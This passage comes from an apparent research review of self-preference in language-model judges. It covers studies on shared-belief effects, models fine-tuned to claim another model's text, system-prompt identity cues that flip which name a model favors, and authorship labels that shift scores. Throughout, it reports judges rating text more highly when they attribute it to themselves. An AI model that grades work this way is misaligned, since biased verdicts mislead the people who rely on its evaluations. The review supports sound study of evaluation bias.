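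The samples were small, and the rise from 23% to 55% would fit a change from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22. Taken at face value, though, these cases suggest that restyling can reduce favoring without reducing recognition. A rewrite may make a bug easier to see without changing how the program behaves, and comparing the programs' results wouldn't reveal this.

### Agreeing with an answer without favoring its author

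If shared belief explains a judge's votes, "self-preference" is probably the wrong name for them, since the judge would vote the same way no matter who wrote the answer.

Judges can rely on their own beliefs about the right answer even when instructed to grade against a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether a candidate answer to a question matched a reference answer. They sometimes replaced the reference with a wrong answer, and the judge should then have accepted candidates that matched the wrong answer. With randomly chosen replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may be much less prone to this.

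Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. The judges could therefore follow the instructions when these didn't conflict with their own answers. The task was to match answers, so favoring an author would not explain the errors.

Agreement also affects how judges treat other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that nine judges gave to 39 models with how similarly each judge and model answered questions. They based their measure of similarity on this formula:

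similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of the similarity measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also accounts for whether two models make the same mistakes and how confident they are.

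The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, since good judges resemble good models. After the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge presumably agrees with itself more than with any other model, so the same tendency would make it favor its own answers even if it didn't recognize them.

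Similarly, in the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. They describe this as an affinity, perhaps for a shared style or certain kinds of evidence, rather than recognition.

A judge that shares a model's choices doesn't always favor them. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without labels, seven models scored their own sets higher than other sets, but mainly because some models made sets that nearly every judge scored highly. After the researchers accounted for this and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average advantage for a model's own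 sets was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

Chae and colleagues suggest that the judges may not have been able to recognize their own choices without the wording, which would fit the recognition hypothesis. But choosing story ingredients is a matter of taste, and a model's tastes may be less stable than its judgments about which answer is correct.

### The reading questions with the control-group baseline

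Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same reading questions, comparing a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other models' wrong answers:

| Judge | Support for its own wrong answers | Support for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |

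Two of the three judges showed no self-preference beyond the baseline, and the difference had the same direction against every rival. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's finding that the two smaller models didn't overrate themselves. But Roytburg and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick as judges on these questions, so the baseline results leave out two of the three models that did overrate themselves.

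The synonym edits raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy by 5.35 points, the largest gain among the nine judges, although it had no self-preference to remove when measured against the baseline. The edits may have worked on it in some other way, perhaps by making its answers less familiar. Alternatively, the other models may have given better arguments for their wrong answers, which could hide a small self-preference.

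Llama 4 Scout's remaining 6.5 points could still reflect belief. Each question had three wrong options, so another model's wrong answer could differ from Scout's. If Scout believed the storm answer and the substitute said the captain was ill, Scout would have had a reason to prefer its own answer regardless of who wrote it.

To remove this difference, Roytburg and colleagues ran a version of the test in mathematics, programming and general knowledge in which the substitute had to give the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. On average across these subjects, eight of the 11 judges no longer favored their own answers. The other three still did, by 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B.

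The judge's own response and the substitute gave the same final answer, so agreement with that answer can't explain those three results. The judges may have recognized their own reasoning, found it familiar, or written a better argument for the mistake than the other models did. Roytburg and colleagues didn't run this version on the reading questions, so it's unclear whether Scout was favoring its own explanation or the option it believed was right.

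## Models trained to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues trained the judges instead of rewording the texts. Panickssery and colleagues had already found that models favor their own summaries more after learning to recognize them. St. Amand and colleagues added a new test by training some models to claim text that a different model had written. If a judge favors whatever text it identifies as its own, these models should start to favor the other model's text.

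### Small training sets and four ways of asking

The researchers trained three models small enough to fine-tune cheaply: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI and Qwen 3.0 30B from Alibaba. They prepared 100 examples of each kind of text, using 80 for training and 20 to check progress. Half of the text came from the model being trained and half from another model. Each model went through its training set 20 times.

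The researchers asked the model about authorship in four formats. They showed it either one reply or two replies to the same request, and they either quoted the replies in the user's message or put them where the model's own earlier replies would normally appear. In the second case, they told the model that another model's text had replaced one of its replies, or might have.

They taught all four formats using ordinary requests that people had made to chatbots. They also taught the format with two quoted replies using summaries of how-to articles, answers to sensitive questions, and computer programs, for a total of seven kinds of training.

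They then tested each model on formats and subjects that its training had left out. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy at recognizing its own text rose or fell, averaged over the relevant kinds of training:

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two quoted replies | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| One quoted reply | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Two replies in the model's own place | +7 | +7 | +50 |
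| One reply in the model's own place | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Chat requests | +15 | +30 | +18 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Programs | 0 | −11 | +33 |

Qwen's training in one format carried over well to another, while GPT-OSS's hardly carried over at all. GPT-OSS did get 30 points better at recognizing its own replies to chat requests after training on other subjects. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the models learned general features of their own writing rather than shortcuts that work in only one format.

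Qwen's results by subject don't fit that conclusion well. Training on other subjects made Qwen worse at identifying its own summaries and its own answers to sensitive questions, which shouldn't happen if it had learned what its writing is like in general. It may instead have learned a cue, such as length or layout, that helps with some kinds of text and misleads with others. Every model had instructions to write its summaries as one very long paragraph, so a habit such as using lists would no longer identify its text. The researchers didn't control for length or for whether the answers were correct.

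### From authorship to quality

None of the training examples asked about quality. To test whether training affected the model's preferences, the researchers used two questions that closely resembled the ones about authorship. Given two replies, the model said which it would rate as higher quality. Given one reply, the model said whether it met the model's own standards, and the score rose only if the model accepted its own replies more readily than other models'.

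After recognition training, the models' preference for their own text rose by a median of 25 percentage points with two replies and 7 points with one. Qwen's preference rose by 47 points with two replies and 5 with one, Llama's by 31 and 17, and GPT-OSS's by 5 and 12.

The researchers also used a ranking task that looks less like the training, based on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of 805 instructions for comparing models. Each judge ranked its own answers alongside those of all the other models, and the researchers averaged the ranks it gave its own.

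Suppose a model acting as a judge ranks its own answers to three instructions second, fourth and sixth, an average of 4. After training, it ranks the same answers first, fourth and fifth, an average of 3.33, which is a gain of 0.67 places. The model wrote these answers before the training, so their quality hasn't changed.

After learning to pick its own reply from two quoted ones, GPT-OSS ranked its text 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its text 0.45 places higher. A judge could produce a gain of 0.76 by moving its answer up one place on about three out of four instructions. Training with one quoted reply had smaller effects, 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. The shifts were weaker and less consistent when the training put replies where the model's own would appear, or used other kinds of text.

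Llama ranked its own text lower after five of the seven kinds of training. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, had trouble applying an either-or decision to a ranking. Llama had chosen its own text more often when asked directly about quality, so the two measures of preference can disagree. GPT-OSS had the opposite mismatch. Its gain was the largest of any model in the ranking but the smallest when choosing between two replies.

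The researchers didn't check whether the rankings became less accurate. If a judge had been underrating its own text, moving that text up could have made the ranking more accurate. The gains therefore show that preferences shifted, but not how much of the shift is bias.

### Teaching the opposite answer

A model trained to tell its own text from another model's may simply have become more sensitive to style. If it already preferred its own style, it would now detect that style more reliably and favor it more often, no matter who wrote the text.

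To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's replies as its own. They also trained Qwen to claim the replies of GPT-OSS 120B, a larger version, because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller version's text from its own. After this training with two quoted replies, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's text 0.33 places higher.

GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's text higher after learning to claim it as its own. Greater sensitivity to the difference between the two models' styles doesn't explain this result alone. Suppose GPT-OSS tends to write lists, Qwen tends to write paragraphs, and GPT-OSS prefers lists. Learning to claim either style should make GPT-OSS more sensitive to the difference, because it has to tell the two apart in both cases. If nothing else changed, both kinds of training should strengthen its preference for lists.

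This argument has a gap because the judges ranked many models' answers, so GPT-OSS's text and Qwen's could both have risen at the expense of the rest. The researchers report only how far each judge moved the text it had learned to claim. If GPT-OSS also ranked Qwen's text higher after learning to recognize its own, the rise in Qwen's ranking after GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text would be weaker evidence.

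The questions with two replies help close this gap, since a model can choose one reply more often only by choosing the other less often. GPT-OSS chose its own text 5 points more often after learning to claim it, and Qwen's text 52 points more often after learning to claim that instead. Qwen chose its own text 47 points more often after learning to claim it, and GPT-OSS 120B's text 8 points more often after learning to claim that. Both models' preferences shifted toward the text they were trained to claim, though one of the two shifts was small for each model.

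Qwen's small shift is puzzling because it had learned the false claim thoroughly, at least for some kinds of text. It claimed GPT-OSS 120B's summaries 75 points more often than before and its answers to sensitive questions 95 points more often, though its training had covered neither. The 95-point rise may partly reflect an obvious cue, since GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of the sensitive questions. If claiming a text were enough to make a model prefer it, Qwen's preference should probably have risen by more than 8 points with two replies, and should have risen with one reply, where it didn't change. But if Qwen already preferred GPT-OSS 120B's replies most of the time, its preference had little room to rise.

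If claiming authorship did cause these shifts, then favoring depends on a model attributing the text to itself, even if the attribution is wrong. GPT-OSS had not written the text it moved up by 1.14 places.

### A habit of picking the same text

The shift toward another model's text could also come from a habit carried over from one question to another, as may have happened with GPT-3.5's summaries. GPT-OSS was trained to pick Qwen's reply from every pair, so it may keep picking that reply when the question is about quality. The prompts share a layout and end with the same instruction to answer "1" or "2," which makes this easy.

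Earlier research found that models fine-tuned to judge text can become insensitive to what the prompt asks. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested four such judges, all fine-tuned by other researchers, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). They asked two of the judges about specific matters, such as whether an answer contained made-up facts, then repeated the test with each judge's original, more general question. The results were usually about the same. On one set of answers, a judge called Auto-J scored 58.3% with the specific question and 59.6% with the general one.

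Huang and colleagues concluded that training on a single task had turned the judges into classifiers for that task. But the question's wording still affected scores in at least one case. Auto-J scored 86.9% at choosing the safer of two replies when the question was about safety, and 71.8% with its original question.

Changing the format hurt performance much more. Prometheus, which had learned to score one answer at a time, chose correctly between two answers only 24.6% of the time, while a judge trained on pairs scored 82.4% on the same test. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that Prometheus 2, which its developers designed to apply any criteria a user supplies, did worse than a general-purpose model of similar size on all but one set of tests. This evidence is weaker because a judge can do badly with new criteria for many reasons besides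 a habit left over from training.

If a habit explains the results of St. Amand and colleagues, it should carry over more easily to a new question in a familiar format than to a new format. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Preference rose most with two replies, where the prompts were most alike, and the ranking shifted most after the training that most resembled judging. Llama's answers also changed on the similar questions, but its ranking did not shift in the same direction.

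The ranking results for GPT-OSS and Qwen are harder to explain this way, because ranking doesn't involve answering "1" or "2." But the models may have learned something broader, such as that text like Qwen's is the right choice, and this could affect where they rank it.

That broader habit should also raise the ranking of similar text by other models. For instance, if Qwen's replies are unusually long, GPT-OSS might have learned to favor long replies, and every model that writes at length would move up. Comparing how GPT-OSS ranked those models before and after training would help show whether it had come to favor Qwen's text in particular.

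### Picking a text without claiming it

To distinguish the effect of claiming a text from a habit of picking it, researchers would need to train a model to correctly identify which text the other model wrote. Neither St. Amand and colleagues nor Panickssery and colleagues did this.

GPT-OSS could see the same pairs as before, but with the question "Which response did the other model write?" The correct answer would be Qwen's. GPT-OSS would then get as much practice at picking Qwen's text as it did when it learned to claim that text, while learning that the text is not its own. Another copy of GPT-OSS could learn the false answer to the same question, picking its own text as the other model's. The two explanations predict the following:

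| Question during training | Text that GPT-OSS learns to pick | Text that rises if the habit carries over | Text that rises if favoring follows the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is yours? | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Which is yours? | Qwen's | Qwen's | Qwen's |
| Which is the other model's? | Qwen's | Qwen's | Its own |
| Which is the other model's? | Its own | Its own | Qwen's |

St. Amand and colleagues asked only "Which is yours?", where both explanations predict the same result. With the other question, the predictions are opposite.

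The last column is based on the assumption that if GPT-OSS learns to attribute one of two texts to the other model, it will attribute the remaining text to itself. Researchers could check this by asking it after training which text was its own. If it kept picking the text it had been trained to pick, that would be evidence that habits carry over between questions.

An even simpler control would use a question unrelated to authorship. The researchers could tell GPT-OSS that the replies came from two folders, always assign Qwen's to folder B, and train GPT-OSS to pick the reply from folder B. If GPT-OSS then ranked Qwen's text higher, it couldn't be because GPT-OSS had learned to claim that text as its own.

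These controls wouldn't show whether the claim or the preference came first. As with GPT-3.5, the training might change which text GPT-OSS prefers, and GPT-OSS might then claim that text because it prefers it.

Researchers could avoid the problem of habits by steering a model's internal activity, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with Llama, because this changes what the model says about authorship without training it to answer any question. But steering may affect more than authorship, since strongly subtracting the authorship pattern also modestly affected Llama's answers in an unrelated task, recognizing people's names.

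Labeling a text doesn't require training either. Chae and colleagues suggest that their judges responded to a "self" or "other" label much as a judge might respond to its own conclusion about who wrote a text. If so, claiming authorship could have caused at least part of the shift toward Qwen's text. But a model's response to a label doesn't show how training changed GPT-OSS.

### Training that lowers recognition

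All of these experiments taught models to claim text, whether their own or another model's. In contrast, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) included training meant to reduce recognition to chance, though it didn't measure preference. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues were studying how models trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, come to behave badly on unrelated topics. They trained some models on 2,000 pairs of summaries with correct answers about which summary was the model's own, and others on the same kind of pairs with random answers.

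They also compared recognition training with unrelated training. After harmful training had raised GPT-4.1's average score for bad behavior to 0.49, recognition training brought it down to below 0.1. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so without these comparisons the researchers might have wrongly credited the improvement to recognition itself. Recognition training stood out more when it came before the harmful training, limiting the damage more consistently than the other methods did.

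If the models trained on random answers were asked which summary they prefer, habits could affect their answers too. A model that has learned to answer "Which summary did you write?" at random might also answer "Which summary is better?" at random. Its preference for its own summaries would then disappear even if that preference had never depended on recognition.

The models given only the harmful training might provide a better test. Nearly all of them fell to about chance at picking out their own summaries, although the training had nothing to do with choosing between summaries. If these models favored their own summaries both before and after the training, that would be evidence that self-favoring doesn't require self-recognition. If they stopped favoring them, the cause would be less clear, because the training also changed their behavior in many other ways.

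## Telling a model who it is, or who wrote what it reads

To test whether attribution is enough for self-favoring, an experimenter can tell a model which model it is, or who produced the item it is about to score, instead of training the judge or rewording its text. If the model then favors whatever the experimenter has called its own, it can do so without recognizing its own work.

### Dividing "love" and "agony" between two names

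Lehr and colleagues' main task, adapted from an earlier study of bias in language models, resembles the Implicit Association Test that psychologists give people. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and 16 words in random order. Half are pleasant, like "love" and "peace," and half are unpleasant, like "war" and "agony." The model writes one of the names after each word. Its score is the percentage of words it assigns in its own favor, with pleasant words going to itself and unpleasant words to the rival, so 50% means no preference. In one typical answer, GPT-4o assigned all eight pleasant words to itself and all eight unpleasant words to Gemini.

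The project grew to 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, the researchers had recently submitted the work for publication.

They started with the public websites, running each comparison 80 times. GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% against GPT-4o and 93% against Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and 93% against its two rivals. These figures exclude some answers, mostly ones in which a model gave itself every word to avoid attaching bad words to a competitor. Claude did this most often. Including those answers lowers its score against Gemini from 93% to 86%, which is still a strong preference.

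The researchers then repeated the GPT-4o test through the application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4o scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, over 240 runs each.

In the comparison with Claude, GPT came out ahead in 120 runs and Claude in 118, so the averages hide how lopsided most of those runs were. GPT-4o still gave nearly all the pleasant words to one name and nearly all the unpleasant ones to the other, but which name it favored was close to chance.

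The likely reason is that the website adds a system prompt that begins by telling the model it is ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. Without that line, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When the researchers asked it through the API which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. On the website, it corrected the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was similarly easy to mislead through the API. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named the right model family in 314 of 320 tries without any help. The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for most of the later experiments because it is harder to give a different identity to a model that already identifies itself correctly.

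### One line in the system prompt

The next experiments added an identity cue, a line such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Sometimes the line was true, and sometimes it named the rival. The researchers also ran a version of the task with words like "I" and "mine" on one side and "they" and "theirs" on the other, to check whether the model linked the name to itself. The table gives the average share of words that each model placed in favor of its real name, or linked to "me" in the expected way:

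| Model and rival | Preference, true cue | Preference, false cue | Link to "me," true cue | Link to "me," false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% | 81.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% | 76.9% | 4.3% |

The true cue restored GPT-4o's preference, and the false cue reversed it almost completely. Gemini was the one case without a reversal. After the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, it split both the "me" words and the pleasant and unpleasant words fairly evenly between the two names. Its identity and its preference both shifted only partway, which fits the idea that the preference follows the identity, although the two tasks are so alike that a single habit of filling in lists could produce both results.

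Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models behaved similarly. With a true cue, all four favored their own names, from 64% for Llama to 99% for Qwen. With a false cue, three switched to the rival's name, while DeepSeek's preference for its own name fell from 96% to 61%.

A false cue might work by drawing attention to a name the model already likes. To test this, Lehr and colleagues invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. When told they were Kingo, GPT-4o placed only 0.1% of the words in favor of GPT, and Gemini placed 5.5% in favor of Gemini. GPT-4o also preferred Ramp AI to OpenAI on every word. Neither model could have learned to like Kingo during training, so existing opinions of it can't explain the reversal.

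The preference also spread to real companies, much as people's good feelings about themselves seem to spread to the letters of their names. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when it had its true identity and on 10% when the researchers said it was Gemini. The shift was smaller for the companies' heads. GPT-4o favored OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai on only 38% of the words with its true identity and on 9% with the false one. The identity cue changed the answers, but the model's existing associations with the two men evidently had a large effect too.

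### When the line says "not"

An identity cue also mentions a name, and the mention alone might make the model favor that name, an effect psychologists call priming. If priming were the only cause, "You are not ChatGPT" should raise the model's preference for GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does.

The researchers tried three wordings on both models. If the preference follows identity, the right-hand column below should be higher than the left. If it follows whichever name appears in the prompt, the left should be higher:

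| Preference for own real name | Prompt says it is not itself | Prompt says it is not the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first wording | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o, second wording | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o, third wording | 44.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, first wording | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, second wording | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, third wording | 77.1% | 87.0% |

The results for the first and third wordings matched what identity predicts, though one of those four differences was too small to be reliable. The second wording produced the result priming predicts in both models. Lehr and colleagues conclude that identity and priming both have an effect, and that the effect of identity is usually stronger.

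A difference in wording may explain the split. The first and third wordings added that the model was a different prominent or major model, which is a strong hint that it is the other one when the task offers only GPT and Gemini. The second wording only ruled a model out. A denial alone may therefore produce a little priming, and the preference may follow identity once the prompt also suggests who the model is. Either way, the priming effect was far smaller than the effect of telling a model directly who it was.

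Gemini's results are harder to interpret than GPT-4o's. It favored its own name on at least 77% of the words even after the researchers told it that it wasn't Gemini. It may have favored the name before it was given any cue, or the denial may not have changed which model it identified as. The researchers tested only GPT-4o without a system prompt, so it's hard to say how much of Gemini's 99% preference when told it was Gemini came from that cue.

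### Whether the models are playing a part

GPT-4o took on the Kingo identity easily, which suggests another explanation. A model may treat "You are Kingo" in a system prompt as an instruction to write what a character called Kingo would write, including the character's high opinion of itself. Praise written in that role wouldn't be self-favoring.

Lehr and colleagues offer two arguments against this. For the first, they added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased." A model that adopts whatever role it is given should then act neutrally. But GPT-4o's preference for its own name over Gemini's fell only from 94% to 84%, and Gemini's preference for its own name stayed at 99%.

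This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for GPT-4o. With the instruction, GPT-4o refused the task 65 times, which it had not done before, and the researchers left refusals out of the scores. Refusing is a sensible way to stay neutral when asked which of two products goes with "agony," so the scores miss part of the instruction's effect. Gemini never refused, so its result doesn't have this problem. But the prompt still included "You are Gemini Flash," and a model could keep playing that role while claiming to be fair, as a biased person might.

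The second argument comes from a test that used pronouns instead of names. The models divided the pleasant and unpleasant words between "I," "me" and "myself" on one side and "they," "not me" and "other" on the other. Even with no system prompt to assign them an identity, GPT-4o favored the first group on 99.9% of the words and Gemini on 78%. Lehr and colleagues take this to mean that the models already associate "me" with "good," and that an identity cue links "me" to a particular name.

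That account explains the Kingo result, but models learned these pronouns from people, who tend to write more kindly about themselves than about "others." A model could pair "me" with "love" because people do, even if "me" doesn't refer to the model. The researchers suggest that the link may come from the language in the models' early training, which fits both explanations.

A more direct test would ask a model with no identity cue to predict how another model, called Kingo, would fill in the list. If the predictions matched the answers the same model gives when told it is Kingo, role-play would be enough to explain the preference. If the predictions showed a much weaker preference, role-play would be a poor explanation.

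On either account, the identity the researchers supplied determined which name the models favored. The task contained none of the models' own writing, so they had nothing to recognize. The role-play objection casts doubt only on whether the models value their assigned name more highly in any sense beyond what they write.

### Job candidates and medical chatbots

Sorting words has no consequences, so the researchers also asked the two models for advice on decisions they presented as real. In one scenario, a marketing firm wanted an opinion on a job candidate who, according to the notes, thought one AI model would change the world and another was overrated. In the other two, a software firm was considering a security product and a hospital a chatbot for patients. Each product ran on one model, and the description called that model vastly superior to its rival.

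The shifts were small on the seven-point scale. When told its true identity, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The largest difference was in the hospital scenario, where GPT-4o, told it was Gemini, gave 5.12 for safety to the Gemini chatbot and 4.57 to the GPT chatbot.

Across 24 such comparisons, the models significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20. In one, Gemini with its true identity significantly favored the other option, rating a Claude chatbot as safer than a Gemini one. If someone drew one rating at random for each option, the matching option would win 65.6% of the time. Asking the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this figure, which fell from 66.1% to 64.9% in the six experiments that included the request.

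These scenarios make simple role-play a little less likely as an explanation, since nobody asked the models to compare themselves with anyone. But the candidate insulted one model while praising the other, so the ratings combine a liking for praise with a dislike of insults. The models were also judging things that mentioned their name. To learn how a model judges work it believes it produced, the experimenter has to label the work.

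### Story ingredients in place of prose

Chae and colleagues did this in their story-ingredient experiment, whose ten judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judges had read finished stories, they might have preferred their own because of familiar wording or better writing, as well as because of a label.

Each model chose from 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. It picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times.

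Each judge then scored all 300 sets, without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether the ingredients depended on one another, and whether they added up to a story worth telling.

Some judges scored their own sets much higher than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more, but nearly every judge scored Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi was mostly agreeing with the rest. Other judges scored their own sets lower, including Grok 4.3, which gave its own 0.67 points less. After the researchers corrected for such differences and dropped the two least discriminating judges, the average advantage for a judge's own sets was almost exactly zero.

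That conclusion depends somewhat on the method. In a second analysis, the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed each to have its own degree of self-preference. The average advantage was then 0.18 points, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible with either no self-preference or a modest amount. The judges varied a good deal around that average.

### What two short phrases did to the scores

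The labeled test used sets that a judge had scored about equally. It presented each set both as the judge's "own selection" and as the choice of "another language model." Neither label named a model, so a rival's reputation could not influence the judge, and the test did not depend on the judge recognizing its own name.

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, and the true source changed it by 0.02. A false label had as large an effect as a true one. The label's effect was larger for originality (0.53) and for how well the ingredients depended on one another (0.57) than for coherence (0.29).

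This is the clearest evidence that attribution alone can produce favoring. The judge didn't have to recognize its own choices, and half of the sets labeled as its own contained none of them. People who own a mug likewise know it is theirs because someone told them.

All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label than under the other one, but they got there in different ways. The table compares each judge's labeled scores with its earlier scores for the same sets without labels:

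| Judge | Own sets minus others', no labels | Change with "own" label | Change with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
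| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six judges raised their scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for sets labeled as someone else's. Claude and DeepSeek only raised them, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from the "other" label.

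GPT-5.5 valued a set less when it was labeled as another language model's, but not more when it was labeled as its own, so "self-favoring" may be the wrong name for the effect. GPT-5.5 might have learned that people distrust text from language models. A third label crediting the set to a person would help to separate this explanation from self-favoring. If GPT-5.5 marked down the other model's set but not the person's, its behavior would look more like prejudice against AI than self-favoring.

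The label's effect also had little to do with how a judge scored its own unlabeled sets. The smaller Qwen model scored its own sets lowest relative to other models' sets, yet the labels changed its scores the most.

The wording of the "own" label could account for part of the result. Besides assigning authorship, it included the claim that the judge had earlier picked these ingredients as the most useful for writing a story. A low score would have contradicted an opinion the judge had supposedly already expressed, so the judge may have been trying to stay consistent.

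Chae and colleagues suggest that the judges couldn't recognize their own choices without labels. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the judges which sets they thought were theirs. The unlabeled result would look the same if the judges had recognized their sets but this hadn't affected their judgments.

### A proposal that is better but harder to carry out

Story ingredients are an unusual thing to judge, so the researchers repeated the labeled test with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 on a form developed for human reviewers. The researchers then matched proposals with similar overall scores and added the same two kinds of label.

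The "own" label raised scores by 0.20 points overall, 0.24 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement, but lowered them by 0.12 for feasibility. It made no clear difference to how effective the judges expected a proposal to be. Who had actually written the proposal again made no detectable difference.

The drop in feasibility is hard to explain if the label simply makes a judge like everything about a proposal more. Perhaps proposals that seemed more original also seemed harder to carry out. Or a model may think more about doing the work when it takes a proposal to be its own. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

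The label also had a smaller effect on proposals. It shifted their overall score by about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% for the story ingredients. A proposal gives a judge much more information than a list of 20 sentences does, which may reduce the label's influence.

### Labels that name real models

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that swapping the names beside two summaries could change which one a model preferred. A real name brings in the author's reputation as well as indicating who wrote the text, and later work suggests that the reputation can have the larger effect.

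In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. All three models then voted for the best post on each topic, first without labels, then with true labels, then with two sets of false labels.

Without labels, each judge gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes, well above the third expected by chance. True labels raised Claude's share from 47% to 60%, but lowered ChatGPT's from 50% to 45% and Gemini's from 45% to 11%. If knowing that a post is one's own increases favoring, all three shares should have risen.

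Gemini still favored its own posts when the researchers labeled them "Claude," giving them 51% of its votes. Claude gave its own posts only 18% when they were labeled "Gemini," but 54% when they were labeled "ChatGPT," which is more than it gave them without labels. These figures fit better with a shared tendency to favor the Claude label and disfavor the Gemini label than with Saraf and colleagues' statement at one point that the judges consistently favored whatever they believed to be their own.

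The experiment used only 30 posts and three judges, and whenever one post had a false label, the others did too. A vote for a post labeled "Claude" might therefore have been a vote against one labeled "Gemini." A name also works as a self-label only if the judge identifies itself by that name, which GPT-4o often doesn't do unless it is given the name. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably identified itself as Gemini in tests by Lehr and colleagues. If it also did so here, it marked down posts it could have identified as its own.

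In two studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned nearly all the pleasant words to its own name when tested on its public website, but avoided posts labeled with that name when acting as a judge. The model may associate its name with good things in general but have learned from its training data that other models write better blog posts, which would explain the difference. Anonymous labels avoid the effect of such expectations, so they are better evidence about self-favoring, though named labels are closer to what happens when a published ranking shows which model wrote what.

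### Putting the text in the model's own turn

In practice, a model rarely reads a sentence telling it that it wrote something. More often, it writes an answer and the user asks in the next message whether the answer is any good, so the conversation shows who wrote it.

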